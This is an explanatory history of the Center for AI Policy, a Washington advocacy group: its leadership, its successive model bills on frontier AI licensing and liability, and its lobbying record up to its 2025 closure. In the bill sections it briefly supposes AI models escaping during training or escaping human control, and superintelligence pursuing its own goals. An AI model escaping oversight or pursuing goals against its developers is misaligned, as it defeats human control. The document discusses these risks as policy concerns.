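# The Center for AI Policy: its founders, Jason Green-Lowe and its closure in 2025

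## What was the Center for AI Policy, and who founded and led it?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a nonprofit advocacy organization in Washington, D.C. From June 2023 until its money ran out in 2025, it lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. CAIP focused mainly on catastrophic risk, by which it meant the risk that AI kills millions of people or causes civilization to collapse. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, led it at first. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, took over within its first year and ran it until it closed. CAIP was separate from the similarly named Center for AI Safety and AI Policy Institute.

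CAIP deliberately focused on Congress. In May 2025, when it had about a month of funding left, Green-Lowe argued in a long appeal for donations that only Congress had both the power to overrule multi-billion-dollar companies and a habit of leaving its laws in place. He contrasted this with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the next president canceled on taking office. The appeal is also one of the fullest accounts of CAIP's early history, though Green-Lowe wrote it to raise money.

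### Lobbying, model bills and the people who pay

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit under the US tax code meant for "social welfare" groups. It could lobby for particular bills as much as it liked, and it could endorse candidates so long as electioneering was not its main activity. It did both, endorsing two candidates for Congress in 2024. Most charities are 501(c)(3)s, which may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates, but whose donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. CAIP's donors got no deduction, and many foundations, as well as many of the accounts through which wealthy Americans give, cannot send money to a 501(c)(4) at all.

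Green-Lowe wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no other organization combined this tax status with a focus on Congress, a public demand for mandatory rules on every American AI developer, and a network of grassroots volunteers. Each of these can be found elsewhere in AI policy.

CAIP mainly offered Congress model legislation, a complete draft bill written by an outside group that legislators can adopt in whole or in part. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a model bill has no legal force and may never be enacted, even in part, but it gives congressional offices specific text to debate. Green-Lowe called CAIP's bill a "proof of concept" and compared it with the one-page framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September 2023. He wrote that the two senators never turned their framework into a bill. A one-page framework can endorse "oversight"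 without specifying, as a bill must, which companies are covered, which official decides, and what happens to a developer who ignores the decision.

A small group of donors funds this kind of work. The largest funder of AI safety in CAIP's time was Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backed CAIP more than once. It mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. There were also smaller grant-makers, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and a number of rich individuals. Many of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort, and they tend to know one another.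 A group that needs donors who worry about AI catastrophe and are also willing to pay for lobbying has few to ask.

### The launch

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, "none of whom had any prior political experience at all," as Green-Lowe put it. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 grant program, and from private donors. CAIP gave these details when it introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it also stated its aim of building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government.

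CAIP wanted a federal authority that would know where the advanced computing hardware was, license the most advanced AI systems, and keep Congress and the executive branch informed of what developers were building. The authority could order frontier development to shut down in a clear emergency, but CAIP was not asking for an immediate shutdown. The reasoning was that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and that a government could not do this unless it had prepared. Larsen did not favor an immediate pause in 2023 because he thought a short one would mostly delay training runs while companies stockpiled chips and improved their algorithms.

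CAIP also wanted to set itself apart from other AI governance groups, many of which, it argued, were developing ideas and building influence to use later. CAIP meant to write legislative text at once and take it to Congress while interest was high, and to tell policymakers openly that its motive was the risk of human extinction. The Center for AI Policy (2023) posted a second, milder announcement on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. This version doesn't mention a stop button, and it says the authority exists to "safeguard AI development." It refers to "catastrophic risk" instead of extinction, and presents this as one of a diverse range of subjects that CAIP would discuss with policymakers, though CAIP promised to be upfront about its focus.

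Both announcements asked for money and staff. In the LessWrong version, CAIP estimated that about $150,000 would pay for one talented full-time employee. Its team was new to politics, and it used the post to advertise for a government affairs director and a communications director, with applications due by 30 October 2023.

### Who held which title

Larsen led the four-person Center for AI Policy in 2023, though the staff titles it published that year varied. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed Larsen as CEO, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. On LessWrong, it listed Larsen as executive director, Kraus as operations director and Green-Lowe again as legislative director, and added Olivia Jimenez as chief of staff.

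These four may have been the four volunteers of June 2023, but Jimenez's background doesn't quite match Green-Lowe's description of a founding team with no political experience. She had worked on AI policy in both industry and government, according to her biography on the Center for AI Policy website. He may have meant experience of campaigning and lobbying, not policy work in general. It is also unclear whether Green-Lowe was a founder himself. He has called Larsen "my co-founder," but in his May 2025 appeal he wrote that he was "originally hired as CAIP's legislative director," and people are not usually hired by an organization they founded. Perhaps he joined so early that both descriptions seemed fair to him. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, credits Larsen with founding CAIP.

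Green-Lowe replaced Larsen as executive director between October 2023 and March 2024. Larsen (2023) signed a letter as CAIP's executive director on 18 October 2023, addressed to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the White House. Green-Lowe had the title by 7 March 2024, when he issued the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the 2024 State of the Union* (2024). Larsen appears as director of strategy in the Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen on AI Measurement and Evaluation* (2024), the first episode of its podcast, released on 16 March. He therefore gave up the top job before he left the organization, which looks more like a gradual withdrawal than a sudden break.

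### Larsen's departure

Larsen came to CAIP from technical research. He had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, and done contract work for OpenAI, according to his biography on CAIP's website. In his letter to the advisory committee, Larsen wrote that there was a significant chance that AI systems would pose serious threats to national security within three to ten years.

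Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe, giving only his own understanding, said Larsen had found political change harder than he expected. Larsen was also frustrated, he said, that CAIP was too weak to accomplish its mission in the few years Larsen thought remained before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Green-Lowe added that Larsen wanted to do research, long-form writing and forecasting, which was not the work CAIP needed from day to day. However, Green-Lowe later agreed with a reader who attributed the departure mostly to private reasons.

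Larsen next became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. *AI 2027*, a long and widely read scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years, came out in April 2025, the same month as CAIP's second model bill. Larsen was one of its four main authors. The work combined research, long-form writing and forecasting, which fits the point about skills well.

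The complaint about CAIP's weakness is harder to set aside, and Green-Lowe did not try to. He agreed that the mission was very ambitious for an organization of CAIP's size and that it would most likely fail. He differed from Larsen over what followed from this. With stakes so high, he thought, even a small chance of success was worth the effort. (Donors drew their own conclusions from the founder's exit, and those belong to the story of CAIP's last year.)

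### Green-Lowe and the professional team

Green-Lowe had an unusual background for the head of a lobbying group. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and went to work for small firms that represented plaintiffs with claims over injuries, firings and evictions. He litigated product safety cases and later advised homeless shelters on complying with the federal rules attached to their funding. He also had some experience in data science, building models to predict housing prices, fines and election results. He had coded neural networks himself and thought he knew them well enough to explain them to policymakers. According to his biography on the Center for AI Policy website, he also taught a course on AI governance. He said he had been an effective altruist for 15 years.

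Green-Lowe said this career shaped CAIP's bills. Litigation had shown him how many loopholes lie between a law and its enforcement, so he tried to draft bills without them, and his experience with homeless shelters had made him dislike red tape. He acknowledged that he had never formally led an organization before. He read management books and consulted an executive coach, and he reported that his staff's feedback was very positive, though he conceded that it is hard to tell when employees are flattering you.

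Green-Lowe took over a shrinking team. CAIP made its first few professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the original group of volunteers quit soon afterwards. He kept writing and editing the model legislation, as he had done as legislative director, while also managing and recruiting staff. Until October 2024 he also wrote every grant application. He estimated that recruiting one employee took about 80 hours. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. It reached its full strength of ten only in January 2025, a few months before it closed, and averaged about six over its lifetime.

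He thought hiring was difficult because the people most likely to care about AI safety, philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to know how Congress worked. CAIP therefore hired some people who cared about AI safety and some who knew Congress, and had them teach one another.

The most senior of the Washington hires worked in government relations. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for Congressman John Mica, a Florida Republican, and had worked on autonomous vehicle regulation for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Kate Forscey had been a technology policy adviser to Congresswoman Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose California district included part of Silicon Valley, and had argued for net neutrality and online privacy laws at the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Their colleague Mark Reddish came from a trade association for emergency responders.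 Green-Lowe credited all three with at least a decade on Capitol Hill, though his account of Reddish's career includes no job in Congress.

On the policy side, Claudia Wilson, who had worked at the Boston Consulting Group and the OECD, estimated what CAIP's proposals would cost companies. Joe Kwon, a computer scientist who had done research at MIT and Berkeley, helped decide which AI systems the bills should cover. Tristan Williams, a research fellow, had worked at the Center for AI Safety. Marc Ross, who had 30 years of experience in communications and had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, dealt with the press. Ivan Torres, a community organizer, built up the volunteer network. Marta Sikorski Martin, a former grants manager, and Kristina Banks, who came from an outside firm, worked in operations.

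Kraus was the only other person from the 2023 announcements still on staff in May 2025. He had moved from operations to writing and, as technical content lead, produced CAIP's weekly newsletter and podcast.

Ross had already left that month to write a book, and some of the others were looking for new jobs with Green-Lowe's encouragement. Kraus went on to write about AI for the legal publication Lawfare and then became an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety. Green-Lowe's main public work from the time of the closure is "An Activist View of AI Governance," a series of essays on why AI advocates deserve more funding. Green-Lowe had planned six installments and wrote at least seven. Kraus recommended the series in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

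## What laws did it want Congress to pass?

CAIP published three versions of its plan in less than two years. Each would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get the federal government's permission, and would have made them easier to sue if their systems did great harm. The plan became much narrower over time. The 2023 proposal could have covered thousands of people working with free models, while the 2025 bill exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training.

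### The 2023 proposal

In 2023, CAIP proposed a licensing authority along with strict liability for severe harms, under which a developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. CAIP's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* also endorsed the senators' idea of licensing general-purpose models "like GPT-4." CAIP offered several tests for which models would need a license, and meeting any one was enough. A model counted as frontier AI if it scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics, or if its developer trained it on a trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read). There were also thresholds for training cost and for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larsen gave the parameter threshold as 70 billion.

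Readers of the Center for AI Policy's launch post on LessWrong soon pointed out that these tests would cover many existing models, although CAIP had said its rules would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Meta had released a family of models called Llama 2 for anyone to download. The best of them scored 68.9% on MMLU, and dozens of modified versions already scored above 70%. The token test was broader still, covering nearly every open language model from the previous six months. One commenter searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and got 3,276 results.

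Larsen conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He had deliberately set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2's score. He argued that there was little point in regulating models weaker than one everyone already had, but that someone might build a stronger one into something dangerous. He dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and said CAIP would move to a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would only have to report. Clearly harmless models would get a fast track.

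He kept the wide definition. He said it determined which models the government would have authority over, not which ones it would restrict, and that it had to be wide because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. A commenter replied that an agency with authority over thousands of harmless models would either examine them all, and become so hated that Congress abolished it, or approve them all without scrutiny. Larsen's fast track was meant to avoid this, but a developer would still have to apply for it.

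Another commenter raised a problem with any choice of limit. If 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) is enough to make a dangerous model today, and better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, then about 10^24 FLOP would be enough in ten years. To stay safe for long, a limit would therefore have to start low or keep falling, and either way it would end up covering a great many people. The commenter wanted regulation to work, and thought CAIP should admit that its plan would affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

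### The 2024 bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 introduced the tiers. A month before the bill was formally announced, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented it as matching one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) gave Green-Lowe's argument for the bill, that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully and that leading developers had acknowledged this.

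The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers.

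| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register a training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
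| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A hardware permit would cover one particular collection of machines, and a deployment permit would cover one version of a model for one set of users, so any substantial change would require a new application. Makers of specialized tools, such as those for forecasting weather or detecting fraud, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

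Three judges, picked at random for each case from those the agency had appointed, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The judges would score the developer's plans against criteria that the agency updated at least once a year. For a training permit, the criteria included how well the developer could predict the model's abilities and how it would stop the model from escaping during training. The judges could approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. A developer who lost could appeal to a board that could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts.

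Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and expects it to fall well short of the frontier. The model starts in the medium tier. The company registers who will train it and where, the most computing power they will use, the model's purpose, and its final benchmark scores, which it would presumably have to forecast. The company then begins training and tests the model every month. In the third month, the model scores 80% on one of the benchmarks listed in the bill. This makes it high-concern, so the company must stop training and report the score.

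To continue, the company needs separate permits to train the model, use the hardware and hold the half-trained weights, and later a fourth to release the finished model. If it had planned a four-month run, a 60-day review would extend the project to about six months and leave expensive chips idle, so a careful company would apply before starting. The drafters also allowed that the agency might lack the staff to meet its own deadline, a possibility Mowshowitz thought they took too lightly.

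If the judges refused a permit and the company trained the model anyway, the people responsible would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Lying on an application, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit or defying an emergency order would also be a felony. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive, since a developer who never applied would risk much less than one who applied, was refused and went ahead.

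The President would have broad powers to declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The emergency would last up to a year unless Congress extended it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI development. Mowshowitz hated states of emergency in general but saw no alternative here. He asked whether a President who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster should wait for Congress to pass a law.

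### The case against the 2024 text

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a rule requiring people to get government approval before they speak or publish, and American courts rarely allow one. Duffield's objection therefore depends largely on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Two readers of the Center for AI Policy's LessWrong post had already argued about this in 2023. One compared licensing with the regulation of drugs and weapons, which rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce, and the other replied that this power does not extend to restraining speech in advance. Mowshowitz largely passed over the constitutional question. He complained that people at Cato call every such bill unconstitutional, which may be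 fair, but they could still have been right about this bill.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, attacked the severability clause, the part of a law that sets out what courts should do with the rest if they strike some of it down. This one called for judges to rewrite an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it, and to keep as much of its protective effect as the Constitution allowed. Mittelsteadt overstated this when he paraphrased the clause as almost literally meaning that AI was too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but then decided that all laws should have one like it. He admitted, though, that American courts do not rewrite statutes by default, and he wasn't sure Congress could authorize them to. That made the clause an odd addition to a bill that was already going to have trouble in court.

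Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had ever read, made a stronger point about the agency's power to make rules. When Congress cancels a federal agency's rule, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again. Under the CAIP bill, a rule would count as different if one important threshold or penalty had changed by 20%. If Congress canceled a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. He was also uneasy about a clause that barred courts from weakening a stricter definition without "clear and convincing evidence" that this was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

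Mowshowitz worried most about the discretion the bill gave the agency. Its judges would score an applicant partly on its resources and reputation, so a developer could follow every written rule and still not get a permit. An administration could use this to shut out newcomers, or to refuse Elon Musk a permit. But if the agency had to approve anyone who met a fixed list of requirements, companies would find ways around the list, and the requirements would have to be much harsher to compensate. Mowshowitz did not claim to have solved this, though he wanted more fixed requirements and fewer scores. Jules Robins, the only other person to take up his public request to read the bill, worried more that its checks on the agency would hinder cautious officials.

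The drafters were not entirely frank about open-weight models, which anyone can download. The bill required judges to weigh the benefits of openness fairly and avoid automatic decisions. But to get a deployment permit, a developer had to show, among other things, that it could trace its model's use, prevent later changes from making it more dangerous, and shut it down if necessary. Nobody can do this once strangers have copied the model. Mowshowitz counted five of the eight criteria that an open-weight model would fail, and concluded that the bill amounted to a ban on high-concern open-weight models. He supported such a ban because he thought the danger was real, and he expected anyone who disagreed about the danger to oppose the whole bill.

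Mowshowitz thought the bill was serious and thoughtful. He strongly backed most of its core ideas, including monitoring, permits for dangerous models and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defied the rules. He thought the liability rules probably went too far and the 10^24 threshold was too low. He showed the bill to an acquaintance with experience in politics, who found it very professionally drafted but thought it was a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could do the job.

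### The 2025 bill

CAIP's Responsible AI Act of 2025 kept the proposed new agency, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, but gave much of the checking to private firms. A developer would hire independent auditors to certify that its model had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The agency would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Republicans had won the White House and both houses of Congress since the first bill came out. Green-Lowe described the new scheme as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

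He also had a reason for audits that had nothing to do with party. Some AI companies already hired outside evaluators, but only voluntarily, so the evaluators had little bargaining power. They often had to rush, and they usually tested a preview version, not the model that customers would get. If a company could not release its model without a satisfactory audit, Green-Lowe argued, the auditors could insist on proper access and report their concerns honestly. He did not explain what would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, except that the agency could reject a poor audit. (A House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license such auditors itself, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).)

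The 10^25 FLOP model would probably be exempt from this bill. New York's RAISE Act gives a rough idea of what the model would cost. The act's definition of a frontier model pairs 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would cost around $10 million, a hundredth of CAIP's $1 billion threshold. A small company could train and release the model without telling anyone. However, CAIP described the exemption as one for developers who spend less than $1 billion, so a very large company might not be able to claim it for a cheap model. If the bill did apply, the company would finish training, commission its audit, and wait for the agency's permit before release.

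This was much easier on developers, but it left two gaps. First, the cost of training a model with given abilities falls as chips and algorithms improve, so a fixed limit in dollars lets increasingly capable models through, whereas a fixed limit in FLOP covers more developers over time. A commenter had warned about falling costs in 2023, when others wanted CAIP to use cost as its only test. Second, the 2024 bill had a permit for training, partly because a model might escape while it was still in the lab. In CAIP's descriptions of the 2025 bill, the audit and the permit come before deployment, which would be too late in that case.

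CAIP wanted the largest data centers to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers were. Any wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report it. Green-Lowe wrote that the government had no list of the country's data centers and could not quickly find out who was building new ones. He also thought these rules would answer the worry that regulation helps China, since they would make American technology harder to steal. CAIP also wanted the government to have emergency powers to act against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, and this time it included compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe argued that without rules made in advance, officials might hesitate too long, or panic and nationalize the industry.

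In CAIP's last normal week, Claudia Wilson finished estimating what these proposals would cost government and companies. Kraus announced the estimate in the newsletter but didn't give the figure.

CAIP gave two different accounts of how strong the 2025 bill was. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable shot at survival. But Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had made its proposals as strong as it could without losing Congress's attention, which was also why it did not ask for a pause. Both accounts could be true, but it would be a lucky coincidence if the minimum humanity needed were also the most Congress would consider. Green-Lowe expected the bill to catch many accidental dangers over the next few years, but not to guarantee safety or permanently stop anyone from deploying superintelligence.

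### Who could sue, and for what

The 2024 bill was very tough on liability. It imposed strict liability, with an exception for honest errors, and joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. Private citizens and public authorities could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen that it would pursue the wrong goals.

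The center's 2025 proposal kept joint and several liability. Green-Lowe wanted to stop developers from passing responsibility to business partners who had too little money to pay. If a large developer and a tiny plug-in maker caused a disaster together, the victims could collect all their damages from the developer. The federal government could still sue when a model created a major security risk, but private suits were now limited to groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Victims of a $200 million disaster would have had to rely on other laws.

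The Center for AI Policy seems to have dropped strict liability after its 2024 bill. Neither Green-Lowe's summary of the liability rules nor the center's announcement mentions it. In the announcement, the center promised to articulate "a standard of care," a term from negligence law, under which a developer pays only if it was not careful enough. That wording isn't conclusive, because the 2024 bill included a duty of care as well as strict liability. But Green-Lowe also wrote of holding developers to the "foreseeable consequences" of their actions, whereas the 2024 bill made them pay for some unforeseeable ones too. Both descriptions also omit punitive damages. Other advocates have since taken up the tougher approach. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable and let private citizens sue them, including in class actions.

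## What did it do in Congress, and did it change anything?

By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. He did not count on Congress passing CAIP's own bill that year or the next. He mainly wanted congressional staff to get used to the idea, so they would have a plan to turn to when something pushed Congress to act.

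### Why Congress, and why not a pause

Green-Lowe expected the federal government to overrule the states if it disliked their AI laws, either by passing a law that displaced theirs or by pressuring a governor. He thought California's members of Congress had pressured Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He also thought the states had too little money to match the AI companies. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, he wrote, while the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. New York has since passed its RAISE Act, so he may have been too pessimistic about the states, though a federal law could still displace that act.

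He had even less faith in voluntary promises, because a single company could undermine them by ignoring them. He wrote that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and then broken the promise without any financial consequences.

CAIP talked openly about catastrophe in its meetings. Green-Lowe reported that many staffers had never heard that AI might cause one, or had never heard the case made calmly and simply. Other groups preferred more moderate bills, such as those to fund voluntary standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAIP supported these too, but Green-Lowe expected them to pass without much help once Congress took up AI, and he didn't want to waste CAIP's unusual freedom to ask for mandatory rules.

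CAIP was more cautious about proposing a pause. When its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, Green-Lowe wrote, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." When they talked about mandatory security audits, offices invited them back to meet more senior people. He accepted that a global moratorium would probably protect humanity better than audits if countries could agree on one and enforce it, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about.

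He did want the government to be able to order a pause. He argued that if it decided on one tomorrow, it would have to hire experts, wait for them to agree on which models counted as advanced, and find out who had the chips before it could tell any company to stop. He thought this would take at least several months. CAIP's bill would have started the hiring and data collection early.

Green-Lowe thought either a mass movement or a disaster might move Congress, and that CAIP was more likely to get its chance from a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act, though both laws had seemed out of the question beforehand. AI safety advocates had arguably missed one chance already. In spring 2023, warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had alarmed Congress, but the advocates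 had no bill to offer and no network to promote it. Preparing for the next chance was sensible, but the plan was hard to evaluate in the meantime, and CAIP had to survive until the chance came.

### The objection about China

Green-Lowe disagreed with the many people who worry that an American AI law would hand the lead to China. He argued that much Chinese progress came from copying American work, so the bill's security rules would slow China more than its audits would slow American companies. He also supported binding international agreements, and thought other countries would take them more seriously if the United States regulated itself first.

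His second argument was about superintelligence. If either the United States or China builds one with goals of its own, both countries lose, so neither gains by neglecting safety. American caution therefore helps if China is also sensible enough to hold back, and he thought there was a moderate chance of that. Caution does harm only if a reckless project would produce an AI that shared its makers' values anyway, and China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it overtake the United States. He thought the chance of both was very small.

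The argument depends heavily on the three-week figure. The permit reviews in CAIP's 2024 bill could have taken nearly three times as long, and a company would face some delay with every new model. The argument also doesn't cover AI that falls short of superintelligence but would still give the first country to build it a military or economic advantage. For that kind of AI, Green-Lowe would have to rely on his claim about copying.

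### Meetings, briefings and a day of demonstrations

CAIP had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe said they met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour. But CAIP held 406 meetings in just under two years, which is about 53 a quarter, or one for every ten members. Either he counted only a fairly small group as responsible for AI policy, or CAIP only reached that pace near the end.

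Staffers often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposals, since offices prefer to support bills that are likely to pass. CAIP therefore kept in touch with groups that had quite different concerns, including the recording industry and open-source developers.

CAIP also held 20 events. At its staff briefings, panels discussed AI alongside a subject Congress already cared about, such as education, music or cybersecurity. Their main purpose was to meet staffers who would otherwise never have heard of CAIP. Tristan Williams, the former research fellow, counted eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. In a separate exercise, according to CAIP, the directors of 911 centers practiced responding to deepfakes and other AI-generated threats.

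On 24 February 2025, CAIP hosted exhibits by AI safety teams from 14 universities in the Rayburn House Office Building. CAIP promoted the event as unprecedented in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). The teams showed how AI could design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones and operate humanoid robots. MAIA, the group from MIT, demonstrated how a scammer could combine voice imitation with automated phone calls. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave the opening remarks and toured the exhibits for half an hour. CAIP later expanded its university network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but it closed before then.

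CAIP's staff also published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers, and news organizations quoted or featured them 46 times. Green-Lowe said CAIP had also shifted press coverage of AI safety advocates from suspicion of their billionaire funders to earnest support. He cited no survey of the coverage, and Williams, who described much the same shift, gave other organizations part of the credit.

All this cost little by Washington standards. Legis1, a website that summarizes lobbying disclosures, lists CAIP's lobbying spending as $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second. The site gives two conflicting totals for CAIP's reported spending, $483,720 and $531,720, but both are about half a million dollars. At its 2024 rate, Meta spent as much on lobbying in little more than a day as CAIP did in either quarter.

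### The smaller proposals

CAIP knew its main bill would take time, so in January 2025 it offered Congress three ideas that it called "shovel-ready" in *CAIP work*. Its *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the details.

The first proposal was to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Federal law had dedicated protections for people who report problems with meat, aircraft or securities, but none for employees of AI companies. CAIP wanted to cover anyone who reported that a company had broken the law, ignored its own public commitments on safety or built a model that might cause critical harm. The second proposal, on cybersecurity, would have Congress set up programs where AI companies and security researchers could share good practice, and require companies to report breaches to the government.

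Under the third proposal, on planning, the government would prepare for failures of AI safety measures much as it prepares for natural disasters. Companies training the most powerful models would also have to write safety plans and share them with the government, ideally with outside auditors checking that the companies followed them. This requirement was a small version of the mandatory rules in CAIP's main bill.

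### Checking the claims

Nobody outside CAIP and the offices concerned can check the three accepted edits, because Green-Lowe did not name the members of Congress involved. He described them as senior and influential on AI, but said naming them would seriously breach Washington norms, which is probably true. He said the edits were of the kind that strengthen a safety office, keep its officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. He blamed the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress.

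CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and the Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* lists seven whose sponsors published its support. Green-Lowe counted only three sponsors' press releases, though he said the House Science Committee had also linked to CAIP's endorsements of several other bills. The Office of Sen. Coons (2025) confirms one of the seven, naming CAIP among six groups behind the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That bill, from Senator Chuck Grassley, matched the first idea in CAIP's plan, but Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no action in the Senate since it went to committee on 15 May 2025.

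Green-Lowe was proudest of endorsing what he called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. Companies make synthetic DNA to order, and he feared that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then buy it by mail. CAIP was "literally the only organization listed as an endorser," he wrote, and he thought it "pretty insane" that no one else had endorsed it. The bill was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), or H.R. 9194. It would have authorized $5 million a year for five years for NIST to work on screening standards, though Green-Lowe mentioned only $5 million. The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the committee approved the bill on 11 September 2024 under another title, and it names no endorsers for any of the bills.

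Two trade groups' letters fit his claim. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 information companies, wrote to the committee that day to support eight of the nine bills and left out H.R. 9194. The App Association (2024) listed the bill in the subject line of its letter a week later but specifically backed only three others. But neither group has much to do with biology, and a biosecurity group could have endorsed the bill elsewhere.

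Even if CAIP was alone in supporting the DNA bill, its support may not have mattered much. The committee approved all nine bills by voice vote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), so the DNA bill did as well as the eight with industry backing. The Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* describes a letter CAIP organized in November 2024, in which twelve groups asked congressional leaders to pass such bills before the session ended. Congress ran out of time, and the DNA bill did not become law that year. The House passed a successor, H.R. 3029, in July 2026, more than a year after CAIP's funding crisis. The standards would still be voluntary, which the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*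 presents as an advantage.

Green-Lowe also suggested that CAIP had influenced Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. The Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed Kean on 30 October 2024 after he answered its candidate questionnaire. Six weeks later, Kean wrote to the heads of the major AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's questionnaire.

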